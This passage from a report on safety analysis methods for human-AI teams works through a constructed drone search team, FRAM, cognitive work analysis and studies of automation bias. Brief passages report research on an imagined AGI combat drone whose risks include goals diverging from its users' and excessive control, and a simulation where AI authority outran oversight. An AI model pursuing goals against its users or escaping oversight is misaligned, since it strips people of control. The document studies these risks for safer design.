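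The study's most interesting result is a conflict between the safety of the Hawk's pilots and that of the ship's crew. The Navy had raised the jet's minimum height after one struck the sea in 2000, and again when less experienced pilots joined. This protects the pilots, but a higher jet is less like a sea-skimming missile, so the crew gets less realistic practice. The broken-links tables show both effects side by side, but they may not be how the conflict was discovered, because the paper's account of the background already mentions it. The number 137 also needs careful interpretation, because several entries for a single link differ only in whether it is a document, a likelihood or a severity that fails to prompt a new safe height.

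Here is how the same procedure might begin for the constructed drone team:

| Broken link | Information that does not arrive | Possible result | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to M | Helicopter's new route | M approves a task across the route | Send H's position directly to M as well |
| M to P | Closure of a sector | P sends a drone into the sector | Let V close a sector over a separate link |
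| V to M | Early return of a drone | M counts an unfinished wood as searched | Show completed coverage, not just assigned tasks |
| P to M | Tasks P has issued by itself | M cannot tell C where the drones are searching | Send a copy of each task through V |

The second and fourth rows describe the same physical failure, the loss of the link between M and P, which has different effects in each direction. The remedies would change the network, so they need checking too. For example, if M starts receiving H's position directly, C and M may each assume the other is watching it.

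Stanton's subjects for further development include wrong information, several failures at once and changes over time. Analysing multiple failures would add a lot of work, because the Hawk study's 31 links form 465 pairs and the analyst would have to consider the relevant information for each. The analyst could sensibly start with pairs of links that could fail from the same cause, such as two radio links that the same jammer could block.

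### When one task's failure spreads to another

Net-HARMS (Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System) is a method by Dallat, Salmon and Goode for finding risks that arise when problems in different parts of a system interact. The analyst considers how each task could go wrong and how that would affect connected tasks.

In the constructed example, suppose V reports a drone's low battery to M ten minutes late. The delay would do little harm if the drone were only circling near the base, but M has just approved P's proposal to send it over the wood again. The drone turns back halfway, and M, who saw the task begin, crosses the wood off the list. The late report and the approval together leave part of the valley unsearched. A broken-links analysis might miss this because the report did arrive. An analyst using Net-HARMS would start with "battery report late" and trace its effects through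 the approval, the flight and the record of searched areas.

Dallat and colleagues compared the method's predictions with accident data and found that it could identify almost all the risks in those accidents. The method's designers ran this test themselves, so it remains unclear how well the method works for others. *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* (Dallat, Salmon and Goode) reports high validity for the pooled analyses of several people. For the drone team, this is a reason to have several people predict risks separately before they compare lists. Broken-links analysis needs the same precaution. *Testing the reliability and validity of risk assessment methods in Human Factors* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, 2022) evaluated both methods alongside STPA and found weak to moderate reliability and validity for all three, with no statistically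 significant differences between them.

### Putting an AI agent in the network

EAST already treats machines as agents, so an analyst can draw an AI system as a node. It is harder to decide what information to attribute to it. Stanton describes one approach in an analysis of the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. This version of EAST is a retrospective method for identifying nodes that did not perform their roles. The analysis found 9 such nodes out of 16 in the task network, 5 out of 19 in the social network and 8 out of 26 in the information network.

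The information network represents the car's awareness through its classifications of Herzberg, first as an unknown object, then as a car and finally as a bicycle. The automation had detected an obstacle, but the automatic emergency braking was off. The task network also includes tasks the car did not perform, such as monitoring the driver's alertness and warning her to take control. This puts the driver's inattention in context without excusing it. But the analysts knew how the journey ended, which made it much easier to see which nodes mattered.

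In *Using EAST to Inform Systems Architecture Design*, Steane, Hart and colleagues (2023) applied EAST to a system that did not exist yet. They interviewed five members of British mountain rescue teams about how they would search for a hypothetical missing person, first as they work today and then with more advanced drones. An independent expert checked the resulting networks. The drones added tasks, including a wait of 20 to 30 minutes for permission to fly, and produced more images for people to examine.

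An AI classifier could help rescuers interpret drone images. Steane and colleagues list the information it would need, such as a target's shape, size and heat and the surrounding terrain. They warn that rescuers might mistake it for an autonomous crew member that replaces the person watching the drone's sensors. They recommend displaying the classifier's confidence level and having a human check its results. These proposals are reasonable, but five interviews about an imagined search cannot show what messages a real classifier would send or how rescuers would respond.

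In *When tomorrow comes*, Salmon, McLean and colleagues (2024) applied the broken-links method and a related one to an imagined combat drone run by artificial general intelligence (AI with broad human-like abilities). They sorted the resulting risks into five categories: poor performance, goals that do not match those of its human users, superintelligence, too much control, and enfeeblement. They expect existing defence design processes to handle most of the performance risks but call for new controls on the others. Since no such aircraft exists, the results depend on what the analysts assumed it could do.

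The theories differ on how closely an AI's awareness must resemble a person's. Gao and colleagues describe matching cycles for humans and AI, in which an agent's model of the world guides its actions and new information revises the model. *Human-Centered Human-AI Collaboration (HCHAC)* (2025) goes further and argues that AI agents must have a structure corresponding to human psychological processes to exchange information effectively. Distributed awareness doesn't seem to require this, since a pilot can use a fuel gauge by reading it, whatever happens inside it.

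In the constructed team, the analyst can avoid guessing about P's inner states by recording what P received, stored and sent, with a time for each. An engineer can then check the log to confirm, for example, that P still had the 09:50 helicopter route at 10:07. If P is a learned model, the log may not show how much weight P gave that route, so the analyst should mark that part of its awareness as unknown.

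AI agents that choose their own steps make the network less stable. *Visioning Human-Agentic AI Teaming* (2026) argues that perception, understanding and projection remain useful for specifying what people and AI each need to register, but questions whether team members who have matching awareness will keep it when the AI's behaviour is open-ended. If P could decide to ask H for a position, it would create a link that nobody had analysed, and H might answer without knowing that C had just ordered a different route.

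## Modelling everyday variation and adaptation

People also create links and habits that nobody planned, and teams often succeed because of them. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* describes a field study of firefighters who changed their tools, rules and routines to suit each emergency. Most of the people interviewed said they had broken standard operating procedures to serve the organisation's larger goals. An analyst who recorded only departures from procedure would have found many, but would not have learned which ones helped.

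In *The Functional Resonance Analysis Method*, Hollnagel (2018) argues that no procedure can specify work completely, because time, tools and information vary from day to day. People therefore adjust to what they have. Their adjustments are approximate because they are usually short of time or information, but the adjustments are nearly always good enough. Hollnagel concludes that success and failure arise in much the same way, which he calls the principle of equivalence.

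Suppose M's procedure in the constructed drone team requires a full inspection of every image. M only glances at images of open ground, where P rarely misses anyone, to leave more time for images of the wood. One day the patrol is lying in the open and M misses it. An investigator who studies only that shift will probably conclude that the search failed because M broke the rule. But if M did the same on forty earlier shifts when the team found everyone, the broken rule can't be the whole explanation. Enforcing it might also leave M too little time for the wood. For this reason, *How to Build a FRAM Model*, a guide on the method's website, recommends understanding the everyday situation before looking for what went wrong.

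The principle has limits. Some causes of failure, such as a snapped aerial, have no equivalent on a successful shift. A habit that has worked forty times may also have been dangerous each time.

### Describing a function with FRAM

The Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) is a way to trace how ordinary adjustments combine. The analyst identifies the functions that make up an activity, describes how their results vary, looks for ways these variations could affect one another, and recommends how to manage them. A function is anything a person, organisation or machine has to do to produce a result, such as reviewing the planner's proposal. Hollnagel suggests starting with four to six main functions, so that the details of one do not distract the analyst from the whole.

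Each function has up to six aspects. The table applies them to M's review in the constructed example.

| Aspect | Meaning | To review the planner's proposal | Function that supplies or uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | What starts the function, or what it transforms | A proposed search task | P proposes a task |
| Output | The result | An approved or rejected task | P issues approved tasks |
| Precondition | What must be true before the function starts | The current search area is in P | M enters the area |
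| Resource | What the function consumes, or needs while it runs | Drone images | The drones photograph the valley |
| Control | What regulates the function | Criteria for approving a task | C briefs the crew |
| Time | When the function must happen, or how long it may last | A decision while the drone has enough battery | V monitors the batteries |

The last column comes from the rule that every aspect of a function under study must be connected to another function. This helps to expose gaps, because every resource or deadline must have a source in the model. In the constructed team, the deadline for M's decision depends on the battery, which V can see but M cannot. The team description does not require V to tell M how much time is left.

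The analyst can limit the model's size by treating some functions as background, meaning that their results stay constant during the activity. C's briefing, for example, might be wrong, but it will not change halfway through a review. Which functions count as background depends on the period under study. "To train the planner" is a background function for one shift, but not for a year in which the supplier releases several updates.

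### Tracing how variations combine

In its simplest form, FRAM describes variation by time and precision. A result can arrive too early, on time, too late or not at all. It can be precise, acceptable or imprecise, depending on what the next function needs. P's proposal to "search the wood again" may be precise enough for an operator who knows the wood, but a new operator may have to go back through the images.

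By default, FRAM analysts assume that technology is stable, that people's performance varies quickly and widely, and that organisations vary slowly but widely. Hollnagel allows exceptions and notes that software can be too complicated for anyone to know fully how it works. Analysts should treat a learned planner as an exception from the start, because P's proposals may vary with fog, snow or tree cover even when the software is running normally. An analyst who assumed P was stable would look for the causes of a poor decision mainly in M.

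A FRAM model shows which functions could affect one another. To find out whether their variations could combine, the analyst has to choose a specific situation. In this constructed one, it is gusty and fog is drifting over the wood. Three people make sensible adjustments:

- V holds all the drones in a sheltered spot during gusts and then releases them together, so P's proposals for them arrive together.
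- C saves up small changes to the search area and sends them in a batch, to interrupt M less often.
- M reads more quickly when several proposals are waiting.

On most days, each adjustment helps. But if C's batch arrives just as V releases the drones, M has an area to update and three proposals to read at once. One is for a second pass over the wood, because fog hid the ground the first time. M takes it for a duplicate and rejects it, so the wood stays unsearched. Hollnagel calls this kind of combination functional resonance, by analogy with small pushes that together make a structure swing widely.

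The same connections can also reduce variation. If V notices that M is falling behind and releases the drones one at a time, the problem may disappear. The analyst could therefore recommend showing V how many proposals are waiting and having C send its batches when none are waiting. Requiring M to read every proposal in full would address the most obvious adjustment, but it would lengthen the queue.

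### A workload calculation

Hollnagel describes FRAM as more qualitative than quantitative, mainly because there is no generally accepted way to express variability in numbers. The constructed calculation below is an addition to FRAM that estimates how much irregularity M's review can absorb.

If P makes a proposal for each of *n* drones every *T* seconds, and a review takes *s* seconds, the share of time that M is busy is:

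ρ = ns / T

With three drones, one proposal per drone every 90 seconds and a review time of 20 seconds per proposal, ρ is 60/90, or 67%. If the interval falls to 60 seconds, ρ rises to 60/60, or 100%.

At 100%, M can keep up only if arrival intervals and review times never vary. A proposal arrives every 20 seconds, just as M finishes the previous one. If one review takes 35 seconds, the next proposal waits 15 seconds, and so does every proposal after it, because M has no spare time to catch up. At 67%, evenly spaced proposals arrive every 30 seconds. After the same slow review, the next proposal waits 5 seconds and the one after that does not wait at all.

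Even 67% can be misleading. If V's release makes all three proposals arrive together, the last one waits 40 seconds, although M is still busy for only 60 seconds in every 90. If proposals arrive at random instead, and every review takes exactly *s* seconds, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait:

average wait = ρs / (2(1 − ρ))

| Interval between proposals for each drone | Time M is busy | Average wait with random arrivals |
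|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 67% | 20 seconds |
| 75 seconds | 80% | 40 seconds |
| 67 seconds | 90% | About 90 seconds |
| 60 seconds | 100% | Grows without limit |

Making P slightly faster, from one proposal per drone every 75 seconds to one every 67 seconds, would more than double the average wait.

The calculation assumes that M does nothing else and spends the same time on every review, however many are waiting. A real operator would probably speed up. If M cut each review to 15 seconds, M would be busy 75% of the time at the 60-second interval, and the queue would stay manageable. The logs would then show prompt decisions, but the quality of those decisions would vary instead of their timing. To detect this, an analyst could check whether reviews get shorter as proposals accumulate, and whether M then makes more mistakes.

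### Trying FRAM on an organisational change

Hollnagel (2013), in *An Application of the Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) to Risk Assessment*, tried the method for Sweden's Radiation Safety Authority on an organisational change that involved no AI system. He defined the purpose of the analysis, identified functions, assessed how they might vary, looked for resonance and sought countermeasures. He used the organisation's existing risk assessment as a point of reference but did not try to evaluate it.

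The study found that FRAM could be an alternative way to assess such a change. Hollnagel did not say which approach was better, and said the choice depended on factors such as the organisation's priorities, its culture and its regulator's requirements. The authority saw no need for further research at the time. The case shows that an analyst can use FRAM to examine a reorganisation before it happens, but it does not show that doing so prevents more harm. For the constructed team, a similar study could examine a plan to merge the jobs of M and V.

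Hollnagel also supervised Macchi's (2010) doctoral thesis, *A Resilience Engineering approach to the evaluation of performance variability*, which developed FRAM for assessing the safety of air traffic management. Independent use is therefore an important test of FRAM. Some safety specialists describe the method as slow and complicated.

### Who could do the work?

FRAM starts from how people work now, which is a problem if a new AI system will change the work. Even a very detailed record can quickly become outdated. The anthropologist Hutchins recorded step by step how the crew of the USS Palau fixed the ship's position. When the gyrocompass failed, the crew reorganised the task, and his record no longer described their work.

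Cognitive work analysis avoids this by modelling the limits within which people and machines can work, including in situations nobody has observed. Naikar and colleagues call the approach formative because it models how people and machines could do the work, whereas a descriptive model covers how they do it and a normative model how they should. The analysis has five dimensions.

| Dimension | Question | Constructed example |
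|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What is the system for, and what do its surroundings allow? | Find the patrol and keep aircraft apart, with limited batteries, in a foggy valley |
| Activity | What needs doing in situations that recur? | Decide where to search next, with or without M's link |
| Strategies | In what ways could anyone do it? | Sweep the valley in strips, or begin with likely shelters |
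| Social organisation and cooperation | Who could do it? | C, M, V or P could choose the next area |
| Actor competencies | What would each of them need? | V would need the images and practice in reading them |

The analyst waits until the fourth dimension to decide whether a person or a machine does the work, because the present division of work would otherwise limit which strategies the analyst considers. For example, people under time pressure tend to act on the first familiar pattern they recognise because comparing many options takes too long. Software might make that comparison practical, but an analyst who modelled only current habits would not include it.

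For the fourth dimension, Naikar and her colleague Ben Elix developed the diagram of work organisation possibilities. The analyst uses a set of criteria to rule people and machines out of each activity, and keeps the rest. A person's location can matter more than their formal role, because it affects what they can see and reach.

If M's link to P fails in the constructed team, someone else needs to approve new search tasks. H is busy flying, and C could make the decision but has no images. V could approve tasks if the designers gave V the images and a way to reply to P. This is an alternative to the original design, in which P issues tasks without approval. Giving V the images would have some downside, but a person would still approve the tasks.

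A designer could turn this into a fixed rule that V takes over whenever the link fails. Naikar and colleagues go further, arguing that nobody can predict every situation, so the design should support several overlapping arrangements and let the team settle on one as events unfold. V might approve tasks in calm weather, and C might do so when V is busy landing a drone. This makes the team less dependent on any one member, but C and V could each leave a proposal for the other to approve. In the armed forces, somebody must also have delegated the authority beforehand. Such arrangements involve dynamic authority, so an analyst should check them with STPA-Teaming before anyone relies on them.

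### What cognitive work analysis has achieved so far

The study of military transport scheduling mentioned earlier, by Emilie Roth and colleagues, comes closest to testing the approach on AI-supported defence work. According to Naikar and colleagues, Roth's team used elements of cognitive work analysis to specify how planners and scheduling software should collaborate. Planners considered more solutions when they could adjust the software's settings and add their own options. This supports designing for joint problem-solving instead of having planners simply approve the software's schedules, although considering more options does not guarantee a better schedule.

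In experiments, workers performed better with displays based on some of the framework's concepts than with conventional ones. Naikar and Elix used the framework to design a self-organising human team for a maritime surveillance aircraft. Naikar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet demonstrated it for self-organising teams of people and AI, and that it is unclear how to represent "intelligent" machines in the models.

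The effort required is another obstacle, since a full analysis covers five dimensions of an entire operation. Naikar and colleagues later thought the final design in their aircraft project had depended more on a broad understanding of the work than on the details, but they could not be sure, because working through the details may have given them that understanding. A team with little time could begin with a rough analysis of all five dimensions and add detail where the possible divisions of work differ most.

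### Systems that are still being designed

Cognitive work analysis works best when designers have a particular technology in mind. An armed force planning its workforce decades ahead may know only that it will use some kind of AI. *Development of Rasmussen's risk management framework for analysing multi-level sociotechnical influences* (Brady and Naikar, 2022) proposes the Sociotechnical Influences Space for this stage. It maps factors that could affect a future workplace at six levels: societal, governmental, regulatory, organisational, human and technological. Links show how these factors could affect one another and four outcomes: safety, productivity, health and acceptability to society.

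Unlike an accident model, the map covers influences on good results as well as bad ones. Each link is labelled empirical if it rests on observation, logical if it rests on a reasoned argument, or hypothetical if it rests on the analysts' own synthesis of earlier findings. These labels help readers see which parts of the map are well supported and which are informed guesses.

Brady and Naikar applied the idea to a future Royal Australian Air Force workforce of people and artificial agents. The exercise was hypothetical because the Air Force had not decided to create such a workforce. They screened 725 review articles, kept 51 for analysis, and added sources through citations, colleagues and further searches. They then sorted the factors they identified into levels, revising the groups until they found no new ones.

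One of Brady and Naikar's examples shows why the levels should be mapped together. After years of investment, a technology might become reliable enough to use, but then a new law rules out the planned use. The organisation would have recruited and trained people for jobs that no longer exist in that form. They suggest monitoring all the levels and adjusting the workforce plan as they change.

The map could also reveal a problem that develops slowly in the constructed drone team. If P becomes good at reading images, the armed force may train fewer people to read them. That saves money at the organisational level but weakens expertise at the human level, and a few years later V may be unable to take over when P's performance drops in fog. Brady and Naikar mention the possible response of leaving the AI unused on some operations so that people keep their skills.

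Brady and Naikar checked whether their map was reasonably complete by comparing it with two Australian government studies of AI ethics, one of which drew on a workshop with 104 experts. The topics overlapped considerably, and the map covered human abilities such as empathy and creativity more explicitly. This suggests that the levels encourage analysts to think broadly. However, Brady and Naikar made the comparison themselves, and they say the map's value for design is not yet established.

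### Possibilities without priorities

A commander who can make only one change will want to know which problem to fix first. Neither a FRAM model nor a diagram of who could do the work is enough on its own to decide this, because both may contain dozens of possibilities, and a remote one can look as important as one that occurs every week.

Defenders of these methods can reply that the alternative is often false precision. Hollnagel notes in his Swedish report that specialists have long tried to assign probabilities to human errors, but that different methods have not produced results that agree reasonably well. He cites a comparison from 1989, so the evidence is old. Still, a ranking would not help the commander much if its numbers changed with the choice of method.

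Analysts can also combine methods. In *System Hazard Analysis of a Complex Socio-technical System*, Frost (2014) modified FRAM for use within a system hazard analysis. *Systems Thinking Accident Analysis Models* (2022) reviews 63 papers on FRAM, STAMP and AcciMap (a chart of an accident's causes at each of Rasmussen's levels) and concludes that combining the models can do much to overcome their individual limitations. For the drone team, analysts would use STPA to define the losses and FRAM to show how ordinary work could lead to them.

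This reply justifies leaving probabilities out of the model, but the commander still needs to set priorities, and logs can help. Suppose that V released the drones together on 12 of 20 logged shifts, and that C's batch arrived within the same minute on 3 of those 12. The combination occurred on 15% of all shifts. Counting it directly is safer than multiplying the separate frequencies of the two adjustments, because the same bad weather may prompt both. If M also rejected more second passes on those three shifts, the problem deserves early attention, although three shifts are too few to prove the connection.

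Analysts can also use logs to check whether a model is wrong. Because the same adjustments can explain both success and failure, an analyst can fit a FRAM model to almost any outcome afterwards. It is better to write down a prediction beforehand, such as "M's reviews will get shorter when proposals arrive together", and revise the model if the reviews do not get shorter.

Counting works poorly for rare events. M's link might not fail once in 20 shifts, but the team could still lose the helicopter the first time it fails. The analyst should therefore rank rare combinations by the worst loss they could cause and common ones by frequency.

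## Analysing reliance and communication between people and AI

Logs can show that M reviewed proposals faster when several arrived together, but not whether M was right to accept them. To judge that, an analyst has to examine individual exchanges, in which an AI system informs a person, recommends something or acts, and the person responds. In the constructed drone team, P informs M by showing which woods the drones have covered, recommends by proposing a task, and acts by issuing a task itself after M's link fails.

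### Trust and reliance

Trust is an attitude, while reliance is behaviour. M may distrust P and still accept its proposals because there is no time to check them. In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), calibrating trust means bringing it closer to how well the system performs. For example, P may find people reliably on open ground but miss them under trees. M's trust is then calibrated if M accepts P's results for the open ground and checks those for the wood. Trusting P equally in both places, whether a lot or a little, would be wrong in one of them.

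Misuse is relying on a system more than its performance justifies, and disuse is rejecting it when it would have helped. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, leads to misuse. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* describes two kinds of error that this bias produces in clinicians. A person makes a commission error by following wrong advice despite having evidence against it, and an omission error by failing to act because the system did not prompt them. M would make an omission error by leaving the wood unsearched because P never proposed a second pass. Omission errors are hard to find in logs, which record M's responses to proposals but not the proposals P should have made.

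| Constructed example | M accepts | M rejects |
|---|---|---|
| P's proposal is safe | Appropriate reliance | Possible disuse |
| P's proposal is unsafe | Possible misuse | M catches the error |

The word "possible" matters because we cannot tell from an outcome how the person reached it. M might check an unsafe proposal carefully and still accept it because the map shows the helicopter in the wrong place, and telling M to trust P less would not correct the map. Similarly, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite the USS Vincennes as a case of algorithm aversion (rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgment). That description fits only if the crew took in the correct information and dismissed it, not if they misread the display.

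Shared mental models, the common knowledge about task and team discussed under networks, also affect reliance. M needs to know what P is bad at, and P needs up-to-date information about M's priorities. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, modelled how such knowledge might develop while a person and an AI plan a strike. In their simulation, the AI's delegated authority, U, grows with trust, T, and shared situation awareness, S, and shrinks with uncertainty about the environment, σ:

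rate of change of U = k₁T + k₂S − k₃σ

With their starting values, this is 0.45 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.25 − 0.25 × 0.35 = 0.18, so authority grows at first. The AI's competence affects authority only through trust, so misplaced trust would also increase authority. Later in the simulation, trust collapsed faster than oversight could reduce the AI's autonomy. The values are assumptions and no real planners took part, so the model shows only what could happen.

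### The Synoptix method

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to find failures in these exchanges early in design. All three work for Synoptix, a British company. Their method builds on the observe-orient-decide-act loop, in which an agent takes in information, interprets it, chooses what to do and does it. The person and the machine each have a loop, and the two may run at different speeds. The method has five steps:

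1. Draw the activity as a diagram with a separate lane for each person or system.
2. Mark every point where something passes between a person's lane and a machine's.
3. Apply a general list of failure questions to each of these exchanges.
4. Restate the resulting failures in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure back to its causes and forward to its effects.

In the constructed drone team, P observes the drones' images, estimates where the patrol could be, chooses a task and displays it. M observes the display, compares the task with M's other knowledge, decides and sends an answer, which P observes. An approval therefore involves two exchanges, one in each direction, and either can fail. M might misread the proposal, or P might apply M's approval to a newer version of the task.

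Larwood and colleagues examine each exchange through two "lenses". With the human intent lens, they ask whether the person is using the output as the designer intended. The machine behaviour lens consists of six questions, shown here with constructed examples.

| Property | Question | Possible failure in the drone team |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often is the output acceptable for a given kind of input? | P misses more people under trees than in the open |
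| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs follow a lasting pattern? | P favours places near paths, so the drones reach remote gullies last |
| Variability | Does the same input always produce the same output? | P proposes different woods when it processes the same images twice |
| Stability | Can a small change in the input change the output a lot? | A drone drifts by one metre and P reverses the order of the search |
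| Uncertainty | How does the system handle uncertain inputs and report its own confidence? | P treats a ten-minute-old helicopter position as current |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gradually near the limits of the design conditions? | In thick fog, P suddenly marks all ground as empty |

Accuracy and bias overlap, but they require different responses. M can learn to correct for a lasting preference for paths, but not for scattered errors. Variability and stability are also easy to confuse. An engineer tests variability by repeating the same input, and stability by changing the input slightly.

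### An air traffic example

Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method on a constructed example of an air traffic control system. An airport uses AI to recommend changes to its runway schedule, and a pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the AI each work out where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence, and the controller then chooses between the two plans. A real incident from December 2023 inspired the example. An aircraft's crew had declared a fuel emergency, and a controller with a complex, heavy workload missed an opportunity to land the aircraft earlier.

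The analysis focuses on the exchange in which the AI recommends a sequence and the controller observes it. The recommendation could keep changing, make no sense to the controller, or take too long to understand. If it makes no sense, the controller loses time and the AI provides no benefit. After this has happened several times, the controller may start ignoring the AI altogether (disuse) or accept its recommendations without understanding them (misuse). Because the same fault can lead to either, training that simply encourages more or less trust could make one of these problems worse.

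Tracing backwards, they find two possible causes. The AI may be receiving data at the edge of the conditions it was built for, or small changes in its input may keep altering the sequence. For the first, they suggest warning the controller or designing for a wider range of conditions than the airport expects, although such an edge can be hard to detect. They also suggest monitoring controllers for unusual patterns of acceptance. Hysteresis, which requires a larger change before the output switches, can sometimes steady an unstable output. For example, a light that turns green above 55% and red below 45% will not flicker when the value hovers around 50%.

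The example demonstrates the method but does not validate it, because the system is hypothetical, no controllers took part, and nobody compared the results with those of another method. Larwood and colleagues work through only failures in exchanges from the machine to the controller. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) lists other ways such a system could fail, such as lacking information that the controller has, or resolving one conflict between aircraft but creating another. An analyst might find the missing information by examining exchanges from the controller to the machine. Finding the new conflict would require a model of the other aircraft, and so a broader method such as STPA. Larwood and colleagues say that their questions are not exhaustive and that the method does not replace human factors or system safety engineering.

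### Do people catch AI errors?

Analysts can use the method to identify that an operator might accept a wrong recommendation, but they need experiments to measure how often this happens. Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

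When the AI gave wrong advice on the easier trials, cadets switched to it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%, after adjustment for differences such as age and AI background. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer when the adviser was described as extensively tested, but this description made almost no difference to the public. The researchers varied the accuracy of the advice separately, so the description could not help anyone spot errors.

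Cadets and the public ignored correct AI advice about equally often, in roughly 45% of the easier trials with AI advice. This figure probably overstates how often people ignored the advice, because it appears to include people whose first answer already agreed with the AI. The experiment cannot show that military training explains the cadets' advantage. Cadets scored 77% in practice and the public 52%, which is close to guessing, so many members of the public had good reason to listen to advice. The cadets' advantage remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but the cadets may have differed in other ways. They also took the test three years later than the public, and only a small course credit depended on their answers.

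Doctors have more expertise in their task, but wrong advice can still mislead them. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' accuracy still fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. These figures are a poor guide to how often radiologists make such errors at work, because the researchers created the suggestions and chose how many would be wrong.

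Supporting evidence can make an error harder to catch. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 questions each. They answered alone, then saw a cited answer from CORA, an assistant based on a language model, and could revise their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

When CORA was wrong and physicians were right, they kept their correct answer in 23 of the 25 cases in which they judged that no citation supported CORA, but in only 8 of the 23 in which they thought at least one did. The numbers are small and the physicians' ratings were not random, so harder questions may explain part of the difference. The result still suggests that citations can give people a reason to abandon a correct answer. Similarly, a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026),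 found that visual explanations did not eliminate the harm from biased AI recommendations.

Feedback seems more promising. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), over repeated trials, people got better at judging when an AI was right, even when its stated confidence was misleading. A drone crew may rarely get such feedback, because if the drones fly over the patrol without finding it, nobody may learn which image P misread.

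Experiments like these also leave out organisational pressures. The Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong Will Our Leaders Know* argues that a commander who trusts their own judgment and is wrong may appear negligent, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. This is a plausible incentive for misuse, though the paper gives no measurements to support it.

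### Does the team beat its better member?

A team needs to accept good advice as well as catch errors. If the AI is right more often than the person, the person can make the team worse by rejecting its good advice. A fair evaluation therefore compares the team with whichever member does better alone.

Chanda and colleagues concentrate on the improvement in the physicians' accuracy, but CORA's own accuracy can be calculated from their counts. CORA was wrong in 48 decisions in which the physician was initially right and in 44 in which the physician was initially wrong, which makes 92 errors in 736 decisions, or an accuracy of 87.5%. The physicians were much more accurate with CORA than without it, but less accurate than CORA would have been alone.

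Other medical trials have had similar results. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. According to *AI Consilium*, a 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues found that AI improved physicians' diagnoses whether it gave the first opinion or the second, but did not show that physicians with AI did better than AI alone.

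*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) examines how much of this shortfall comes from misplaced distrust. Workers using GPT-4o, a language model, were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for the model alone. When they disagreed with the model, they followed it 70% of the time. With better-calibrated trust, simulated by a rule that chose whichever answer was more likely to be right, they would have followed it about 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy, still slightly below the model alone.

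Military evidence on this question is thinner. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) reports that the best of several AI tools produced plans faster and with fewer errors than military professionals. The scenario went beyond typical Air Force training, which may have put the professionals at a disadvantage. The experiment also compared people with software, so it does not show how well they would perform together.

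These results do not justify having M approve everything P proposes. In the medical trials, the physician and the model worked from the same written case, which gave the physician little chance to contribute anything new. M, however, can learn from V that a drone is damaged, or from C that the helicopter has changed route, before P has that information. An average score also gives every error equal weight, whereas one collision could matter more than a hundred inefficient search tasks. The trials do suggest that adding a person is not automatically a safeguard, so the designers should be able to say what M can know or do that P cannot.

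### A reliance calculation

If a share *u* of proposals is unsafe and the operator catches a share *c* of those, then:

share of all proposals that are unsafe and accepted = u(1 − c)

Suppose that 5% of P's proposals in the constructed team are unsafe because they cross the helicopter's route, and that M catches 60% of these and accepts the rest. Then 0.05 × 0.40 = 2% of all proposals are both unsafe and accepted. If M catches only 30%, this rises to 3.5%. With three drones and one proposal per drone every 90 seconds, P makes 120 proposals an hour, so M would accept 2.4 unsafe proposals an hour at the higher catch rate and 4.2 at the lower one.

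| Constructed case | Unsafe proposals | Share caught | Unsafe and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 5% | 60% | 2% |
| M checks less | 5% | 30% | 3.5% |
| P improves and M checks even less | 2.5% | 20% | 2% |
| A faulty tracker misleads M and P in half the unsafe cases | 5% | 35% | 3.25% |

The third case shows how a better AI can leave the team no safer. P makes half as many unsafe proposals, but M has come to expect good ones and catches fewer of the unsafe ones that remain. This concern is realistic because a review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

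The fourth case shows why 2% may be too low. Suppose the designers measured the 60% catch rate in a simulator where P made mistakes but M's map showed the helicopter correctly. In the field, M and P both get the helicopter's position from one tracker. When the tracker is wrong, P plans a route through the helicopter's path, and M checks the route against the same wrong position and finds no conflict. If tracker errors cause half of the unsafe proposals, and M catches only 10% of those but still 60% of the rest, its overall catch rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. The formula still works, but only with a catch rate measured on the errors that occur in the field.

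The CORA study contains a sign of the same problem, since physicians and CORA tended to get the same questions wrong. Before seeing CORA's answer, physicians were right in 73% of the decisions in which CORA was right, but in only 52% (48 of 92) of those in which it was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those 92 cases, or 34%, and in all 31 they had been right before seeing CORA's answer. An analyst who counted only the 48 cases in which physicians were initially right would overstate their catch rate as 65%.

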